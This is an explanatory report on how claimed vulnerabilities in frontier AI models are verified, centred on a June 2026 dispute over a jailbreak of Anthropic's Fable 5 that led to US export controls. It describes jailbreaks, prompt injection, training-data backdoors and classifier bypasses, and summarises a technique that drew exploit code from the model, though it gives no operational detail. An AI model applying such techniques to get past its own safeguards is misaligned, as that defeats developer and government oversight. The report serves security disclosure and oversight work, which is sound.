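# Third-party verification of vulnerabilities in frontier AI models

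## What it means to verify a vulnerability in an AI model

Verifying a vulnerability in an AI model means testing whether a claimed weakness exists, how serious it is, and whether a fix removes it. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. A typical claim is that someone got a model to give help that its developer, the company that trains and releases it, had set it up to refuse. One such claim led to a public dispute in June 2026 between the US government and the developer Anthropic over the model Claude Fable 5. Several proposals for verifying AI vulnerabilities start from the much older routine that security engineers use to check flaws in ordinary software.

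### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is any measure that a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. One kind is refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down certain requests. Another is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. Anthropic's July 2026 post on the safeguards of Fable 5 lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

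A vulnerability is a repeatable weakness that lets someone make a model or its safeguards behave in a way the developer meant to prevent. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a handbook from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly defines software vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. To show a vulnerability, a tester must therefore show that the model's behaviour violated a policy, not just that the model wrote security code. For Fable 5, Anthropic intends to block the writing of malware and of exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack). It expects to let through many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and blocks a large fraction of these only as a "safety margin". An answer to a request inside that margin is weak evidence that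 the safeguard failed at its purpose.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives as a universal example the "Do Anything Now" prompt from the early days of ChatGPT, which worked for questions about cyberattacks, weapons and sexual content. Some techniques fall between the two and unblock one domain, such as cyber offence, but not others. A reporter and a developer could easily describe such a finding differently.

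The same discussions also cover prompt injection and hidden backdoors. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts malicious instructions into text that a model processes, such as a web page it retrieves. The model often cannot distinguish these instructions from legitimate ones, according to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A hidden backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input.

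A dangerous capability is different from a vulnerability. A model that can find software flaws that otherwise only top experts find has that skill whether or not its safeguards work. The vulnerability is the route by which someone without permission gets to use the skill. Reports can easily confuse the two because the same alarming output is evidence for both. Ordinary errors, such as invented citations or buggy code, happen without anyone inducing them or defeating a safeguard. Developers do not always make these distinctions. In its policy for numbering vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) groups jailbreaks with hallucinations (confident false statements) as model safety issues and asks people to report them through separate channels.

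### What a verifier has to establish

The verifier (the person or body that carries out verification) starts from a report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a standard form for this report, with the system concerned, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. The verifier then has five questions to answer.

1. Does the behaviour occur? The verifier repeats the reported steps and looks for the prohibited result. The test has to run on the same system as the original, since a prompt that works on the bare model may fail once a classifier sits in front of it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole.
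2. Does it recur? A model can give a prohibited answer once and refuse the next ten times. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about outputs to state how often the undesirable output appears for the relevant prompts.
3. Does it matter beyond the baseline? The baseline is what the same user could obtain without the vulnerability, for example from weaker public models. A report can be perfectly true and still trivial, because a free tool gives the same help.
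4. Which models share it? Flaws often transfer between similar systems, so a weakness in one company's model may be present in its competitors' models too.
5. Does the fix hold? The verifier tries the original technique again, and then variants of it, because a safeguard that has learned to block one wording may let a near neighbour through.

CNAS proposes that the US government make much of this a standing process. Officials would take in reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it against other companies' models and rate the risk.

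Verification is narrower than discovery, evaluation or auditing. Discovery is the search for unreported weaknesses, and it can be quick. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of attacks in April 2026. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model or the organisation that runs it. Anthropic reported an evaluation in January 2026, in which 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak of its defences. The result showed how the defences held up against those attempts, but it could not confirm or refute any particular later claim. An audit is wider still. A qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims against stated criteria, and may check vulnerabilities as part of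 that work.

A first party is the developer testing its own model. A third party is a body that neither built the model nor is under the developer's control. Sources disagree on whether testers hired by the developer count as third parties, so a company that advertises third-party testing may or may not mean testers it hired. Longpre and Appel call hired testers second parties and keep "third party" for researchers with no contract, while Brundage and colleagues treat auditors under contract as third parties as long as rules protect their independence.

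### How software security handles a reported flaw

Flaws in ordinary software are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which aims to keep attackers from taking advantage of a flaw while it is being fixed. CERT/CC divides the work among several roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, sends it to the vendor that maintains the product or to a neutral coordinator. The vendor or coordinator then validates the report. Some reports fail at this point because they omit the details needed to reproduce the problem. If the report is valid, the vendor prepares a patch and the reporter confirms that it works. The participants publish advisories, and the organisations that run the software install the patch.

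A confirmed flaw usually receives a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit organisation MITRE leads. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) reports about 140,000 entries in August 2020 and about 120 organisations with the right to assign numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws with a CVE number, so federal rules that tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities in practice cover only numbered ones. CVE Program guidance recommends assigning a number to any publicly disclosed flaw that meets the criteria, whatever its severity.

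The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 uses four measures of how easy the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. Four more describe the impact: whether damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and how badly the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer.

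The remedy may be a fix or a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system. A mitigation, such as cutting a service off from the internet, makes the flaw harder to exploit but leaves it in place.

The routine is under strain even for conventional software. Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July said that AI tools for finding flaws have increased the number of reports, which means more work for everyone who has to validate, number and repair the flaws.

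### Why the routine transfers badly to models

Few flaws in models have entered this system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports only one CVE entry about a machine-learning model as of September 2022, for a way to bypass a spam filter. Spring and colleagues examined on paper how the system would handle more. Their test case was a published warning that an attacker can force errors in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its mistakes. The attack can be automated and carried out over a network, and it requires no privileges or user action. It can also change the behaviour of the machine that contains the model, which in a reasonable worst case means crashing a car. The resulting CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum, even if confidentiality is ignored. Spring and colleagues did not believe the score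 and suspected that the scale was at fault. The flaw did seem to qualify for a CVE number under a literal reading of the rules. But nobody knew a secure way to train by gradient descent, so a single number would have covered every affected system without giving the owners a fix to install.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes that last difficulty as a reason to keep models off the CVE list. It argues that CVE numbers exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, whereas susceptibility to hostile prompts is a property of models as a class. When an application passes a malicious query to a database, engineers blame the application, and NVIDIA would likewise blame the software around a model for failing to detect a jailbreak. It makes one possible exception, for hidden backdoors, because a poisoned model is a specific object that people can identify and replace.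 This argument is persuasive for a model file that many firms download and build into their own products. It is less persuasive for a frontier model that one company hosts, because that company also runs the classifier and the interface. The same company is responsible for the jailbreak whether it is classed as a flaw in the model or in the application, and someone still has to verify it.

Little of the routine for conventional flaws applies to AI models under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI will validate a report of a conventional flaw, reserve a CVE number if it confirms the problem, and agree a disclosure date with the reporter. But the policy excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, which is where people use its hosted models. Other companies' policies differ only slightly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*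 (2025) found that 36% of vendors had no channel for reports, and put acceptance at 27% for jailbreaks and 71% for prompt injection.

AI models are probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. A single success may therefore be a fluke, and so may a single failure to reproduce it. According to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told a 2024 workshop that with AI systems it is hard to pin down both the harm and the mechanism behind it. A verifier may reproduce a jailbreak without knowing why it works, whereas a software engineer who has reproduced a crash can normally trace it to its cause.

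The system can also change between the report and the test. A software advisory names the affected versions, and anyone can install one of them and test the flaw. A user of a hosted model can test only the version the developer is running that day. Anthropic warns that its classifiers might change in response to feedback, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. If a verifier tries a week-old jailbreak and gets a refusal, the claim may have been false, or the developer may have blocked the technique since the report. The verifier can't tell which unless the developer has kept the earlier configuration and gives the verifier access to it.

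Training gives a model an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and CNAS explains that no model's boundary is perfect for new inputs. Often there is no faulty line of code to delete, so the developer has to train the model further or make the classifier stricter. In software security, both usually count as mitigations. They also have a drawback that a good patch does not, because a stricter classifier turns away more legitimate users. A developer could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a full check of a fix must cover what the model still answers as well as what it now blocks.

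Finally, the harm from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the finding would have been serious. The same behaviour from a model today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. The abilities of other models even affect whether there is a violation to report. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and a given flaw can leave that category as soon as a competitor releases a new model.

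The existing catalogues and scales capture little of this. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies CVSS 3.1 to language-model systems in healthcare. The scale cannot represent some behaviours, such as an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls, so the paper had to use stand-ins for them, and quite different attacks received similar scores. According to the paper, version 4.0 should do better. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) finds that the standard catalogue of weakness types has limited coverage of prompt-level and agentic weaknesses.

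It is also unclear whom a finder should tell. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, said his earlier work in penetration testing had fixed rules, whereas he disclosed flaws in AI models ad hoc, by writing a paper and putting it online. A flaw in a model that other companies have built into their products affects all of them, and if it transfers to competing models, publication may expose systems whose developers don't know about it. Longpre and Appel propose a central body to route reports to everyone concerned, much as coordinators do for software.

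### Who might do the checking

Four groups could serve as verifiers. Developers receive many of the reports first and can inspect the model, its classifiers and its logs directly. Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already test some frontier models before release, and CNAS wants CAISI to handle jailbreak reports together with the National Security Agency. Hired auditors, whom Brundage and colleagues favour, would be private organisations that examine a developer's confidential information under contract and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Open researchers work without a contract, and Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that developers should give them legal protection and a proper channel for reporting what they find.

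## The Fable 5 jailbreak dispute of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

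According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that it could not rule out narrower ones.

The first public claim came within two days, from a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, among other subjects. Anthropic told the trade magazine SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that getting past the model's own refusals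 does not disable the classifiers. Outsiders had little chance of checking which outputs came from Fable 5. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, takes over whenever a classifier steps in, so a screenshot of a Fable 5 session may show an answer from Opus 4.8, and only someone with Anthropic's logs could tell which model wrote it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, nevertheless treated the bypass of Fable 5 as a fact.

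### Amazon's report and the export controls

Researchers at Amazon were testing Fable 5 in the same week. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first companies in Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers documented a way to bypass the model's safeguards and obtain information useful in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Kahn (2026), writing a few days earlier, said it was unclear why Amazon ran the tests and when it first contacted Anthropic.

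On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him, including those from other companies.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which largely follows the administration's account, instead reports that Amazon and five other companies found the workaround. Only the Fox Business version would amount to a replication, because calls about an existing report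 add no evidence to it. Neither outlet names the companies, and Anthropic's understanding was that the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

An official said the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that a caller demanded at 1 p.m. that the company take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but gave no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A Harvard Law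 Review blog essay identifies the order as an "is informed" licence requirement under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on exporting civilian technology that can have military uses.

These rules also treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

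The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Officials and Anthropic had already clashed over a Pentagon contract, and then over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's side disputes parts of this. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source close to the company said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked, and a spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. The order also covered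 Mythos 5, whose users had lighter safeguards by design. The earlier disputes and the inclusion of Mythos 5 make it hard to treat the controls as the government's judgment of how serious the jailbreak was.

### What each party said the finding showed

The administration gave the most alarming account. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sources made a weaker claim to Axios, saying Amazon's report showed access to "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat. An official added that other companies' models did not raise this concern because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Neither outlet named its sources, and none of them offered technical evidence in public. Lutnick's public statement when he lifted the controls did not describe the finding either.

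On the record, an Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's counsel on potential security risks and that it does not share the details. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, which are short programs that show someone can exploit a flaw. Security teams use them to understand and repair flaws.

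Anthropic's description of the finding changed between its two public accounts. On 12 June it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its officials told the administration that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic was describing the behaviour as a borderline case and as routine defensive work that fell inside the classifiers' safety margin.

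The fullest public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with flaws already on the CVE list and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers eventually obtained repairs and, after several manual steps, scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need a model to do exactly this work.

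These accounts disagree more about what to call the event than about what happened. A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, so the test scripts that Moussouris describes could be the same files as the proofs of concept in the Axios report. Kahn answers her argument by noting that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, and that an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. Anthropic also lists finding security vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that its classifiers should block, even though the purpose may be defensive. A technique that gets the model to do this anyway is therefore a jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, though perhaps a minor one. Moussouris's stronger point is that Anthropic chose the wrong requests to block, but that is an objection to the policy, not to Amazon's result.

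Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, that took a similar position. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, and nearly 150 a day later. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review. They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could do similar work. They were well placed to judge that because many of them use such models, but they knew much less about the finding itself. Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report, although Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in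 the dispute.

Some critics of the order accepted that the government might need such powers. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner says restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted but need a transparent process with consistent standards. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

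### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the Commerce Department would meet three of them on Monday 15 June: Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, who had since moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind. Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, took part for the government, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban*. An administration source said Anthropic had at first maintained that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing, but a source close to the company said it had never refused to resolve the matter. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

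*Fable's return and fallout* reports that the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June, and that Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day.

In its account of the resolution, Anthropic said it had worked with the government to train an improved classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

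The government described its decision differently. In a statement reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-control term for the danger that a technology reaches the wrong users. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter of 30 June was based on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. Lutnick also said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but neither his statement nor the letter, as reported, described the original finding as minor or said that the new classifier had passed a particular test. Fox Business found it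 unclear which changes or assurances had led to the decision.

### Who answered the five questions

Most of the evidence remains private. Amazon's report has never been published, as far as press coverage shows, and Moussouris believed in mid-June that she was the only outside expert to have read it. It is not certain that she read the same report as the officials, because Anthropic said only that it had reviewed a report it "believed" to be the basis of the order. The government has not released its technical assessment, if it made one before 12 June. CAISI's verdict is public only through Anthropic's statements. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the verdict to Anthropic, and CAISI itself seems not to have published a report.

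Amazon's researchers supplied evidence that the behaviour occurs, and Anthropic came to accept it. Their agreement is fairly convincing because both companies stood to lose by it. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic had filed to list its shares and had two models offline. No one else is known to have reproduced the result. CAISI tested the old safeguards, but Anthropic does not say whether CAISI tried Amazon's technique on them.

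Nobody has published how often the technique worked, though Moussouris mentions several manual steps, which suggests that it took the researchers some effort. Without a success rate, the 99% figure is harder to interpret. If the technique had originally worked once in fifty attempts, the old safeguards would have blocked it 98% of the time, and the new classifier would be a small improvement. If it had worked on nearly every attempt, the improvement would be very large.

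The question of the baseline has the most evidence, and almost all of it is Anthropic's. The company ran weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report, with these results:

| Output in Amazon's report | Weaker models that produced it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identifying the vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others |
| Code showing how to exploit one of them | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

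If the results are right, an attacker would gain little from the outputs Amazon obtained. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model made, or whether the weaker models had to find the vulnerability themselves before showing how to exploit it. Anyone can use most of these models, so outsiders could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's code samples and Anthropic's grading rules.

Even with better records, the comparison also could not show whether the technique opened up the abilities that set Mythos apart, as officials feared. Moussouris says the test material consisted of known and planted flaws, and Anthropic called the ones it saw relatively simple. A task that every model can do does not show how much more the strongest one can do. To test for the abilities that worried officials, somebody would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic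 says the technique did not expose those abilities and the government made the opposite claim, but neither has published a trial of this kind.

Moussouris's appraisal supports Anthropic on the baseline, but she read a report and did not run the models. Anthropic chose her, and she was publicly campaigning against the controls, though she also had a tie to the other side because she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Administration sources objected to her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her technical reading. Their objection does show that an expert chosen by the developer may do little to persuade a hostile government, even when the expert is well qualified and unpaid.

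A model can produce the same output without sharing the weakness. Anthropic said on 12 June that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. Those models had no safeguard to defeat, so the question of a shared weakness hardly applies to them. It would apply to a competitor's model with comparable abilities and similar classifiers, and Jassy's remark to Bessent about all frontier models suggests that he saw the problem as general. No party has published a test of the technique against another company's safeguards.

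The evidence that the fix works is Anthropic's figure of over 99% and CAISI's reported approval. Anthropic designed the classifier, ran the test and announced the result. It did not say whether the trials included variants of the technique or how many trials it ran, which affects how much confidence the figure deserves. CAISI was in a better position to check, but it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls and was now deciding whether to lift them. Its reported praise covers the old safeguards as well as the new, so it cannot show that the new classifier made the difference. The praise also seems inconsistent with the department's earlier decision to restrict the model.

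Moussouris wrote in mid-June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique. But the fix did have a drawback, as she had predicted. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it has not said by how much. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

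## The case for developers or governments as verifiers

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic ran most of the publicly described tests, and CAISI ran some too. In developers' own reporting schemes, too, outsiders find a problem and the company decides whether it is real. CNAS would have government bodies make many of these decisions.

### Developers as their own verifiers

One argument for developers as verifiers is that they can look up which model and which classifiers were running when a reporter saw the behaviour. They can also keep every jailbreak they have confirmed and retest them all on the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions regression tests of this kind, which check that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

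OpenAI also tried a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so a good result on that half is some evidence that Astra had learned more than the attacks it had seen. In a harder test, the attackers adapted over several turns, and Astra passed a run of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. A model that withstands 99% of independent attempts would pass a run of 100 only about 37% of the time. OpenAI left its production classifiers out of these tests, so the results cover only one layer of its defences. An outside verifier could copy the method but would need the developer to share its collection of past jailbreaks.

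Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. An outside body would have to obtain the report and access, run its tests and send the result to the company, which would still have to fix the vulnerability.

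The last argument for using developers or governments as verifiers is secrecy. A working jailbreak is dangerous in itself, and each additional verifier could leak it. Anthropic says it wants its own staff and safety partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious actors can use them.

### How a bug bounty runs

Developers recruit outside finders mainly through bug bounties. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes one such scheme. Researchers apply to Anthropic, which invites successful applicants to join through HackerOne, a firm that manages bounties. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions, along with free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its live classifiers. They then try to find a single technique that draws detailed answers across the set. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy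 against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale. It also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

OpenAI's equivalent has a simpler test for success. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, required one prompt in a clean chat to get answers to all five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. OpenAI may also pay smaller sums for partial successes.

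OpenAI also runs a public scheme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools), leaks of proprietary information and ways round account restrictions. Agent hijacking qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the submissions and can pass a report to the company's older security bounty if it fits better there. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may still reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if discrete steps would fix them. That condition favours flaws that engineers can patch, and few jailbreaks are of that kind. SecurityWeek reported that the scheme runs on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, Briefly's short digest of SecurityWeek's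 article, gives the top reward.

Anthropic opened its HackerOne programme for Fable 5 when the model returned in July. Researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks, and can first check them against Anthropic's published list of what the classifiers should block. The list includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and data theft. It also includes penetration testing, which Anthropic blocks until it has better ways to recognise legitimate testers. A technique that only reveals the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) doesn't count.

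| Programme | What it looks for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | Not in the announcements | Security researchers |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000 | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement |
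| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, leaks and account abuse | $7,500 | Open to the public |

Anthropic raised its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in a later program, which covered classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and is described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

The results are harder to follow because neither company's programme pages give the number of reports it has received, confirmed or rejected. Participants can't supply this information themselves, because Anthropic forbids them to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed.

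### What developers tell each other

A developer that confirms a jailbreak protects only its own users unless it tells other companies, whose models may have the same weakness. Amazon did report its finding about Fable 5 to Anthropic, but Amazon was an investor and a Glasswing partner, so this is weak evidence of how direct competitors would behave.

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common framework for rating and responding to jailbreaks. It invited other developers to join and offered to contribute evaluations and tools towards a voluntary industry standard. A shared scale would let a company judge the urgency of a warning without first learning the sender's private rubric, but it would not oblige anyone to send the warning. Anthropic promised on 30 June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but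 made no similar promise to its competitors.

### The temptation to call a finding minor

A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model and annoys customers when it tightens a classifier, so it has a financial reason to conclude that a report is false or trivial. Anthropic called the flaws in the Fable 5 demonstration minor, and on 30 June it placed every jailbreak of the model reported by then in its least serious category. Both judgments may be right, but Anthropic defined the category as well as applying it. Anthropic pays rewards in its biology bounty according to its "sole criteria and discretion", and a researcher who thinks it wrongly rejected a report needs its permission to show the jailbreak to anyone else.

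Developers can reply that they also have a strong reason to take reports seriously, since a real attack through one of their models would harm them far more than paying a bounty or running an unpopular classifier. They can also limit their own discretion by fixing the rules in advance. OpenAI's five-question challenge leaves little room for dispute once someone has a working prompt. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise the calculated rating but never lower it. Anthropic has also promised to give the government the new safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently.

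Such rules work best when everyone agrees in advance on what the model must refuse. They would have done less to settle the dispute over Amazon's report, because that dispute was largely about whether the model's answers were harmful. A developer's rejection of a report deserves more suspicion than its admission that a jailbreak works, but current bounty programmes disclose almost nothing about the reports they reject.

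### Government institutes as verifiers

A government institute has no model to sell and can use information that companies lack. The seriousness of a jailbreak depends partly on what hostile groups can already do and what they are attempting, and intelligence agencies hold classified evidence on both. An institute can also compare different companies' models, which a developer that tests only its own products cannot do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about models from 2025, the leader of UK AISI's red team says that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

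Both institutes have tested safeguards for some time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that they examined several versions of its classifiers and found a range of vulnerabilities, some before release and some after. OpenAI says that a UK AISI team of red-teamers and biosecurity specialists looked for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards, with access to unreleased prototypes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when a model refuses a dangerous request, the British red team sends it thousands of automated prompts, and that the team shares the problems it finds. Most of this work is aimed at discovering vulnerabilities. The institutes could use the same skills to check other people's claims, but neither has published much verification of that sort.

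### The order of June 2026 and the CNAS proposal

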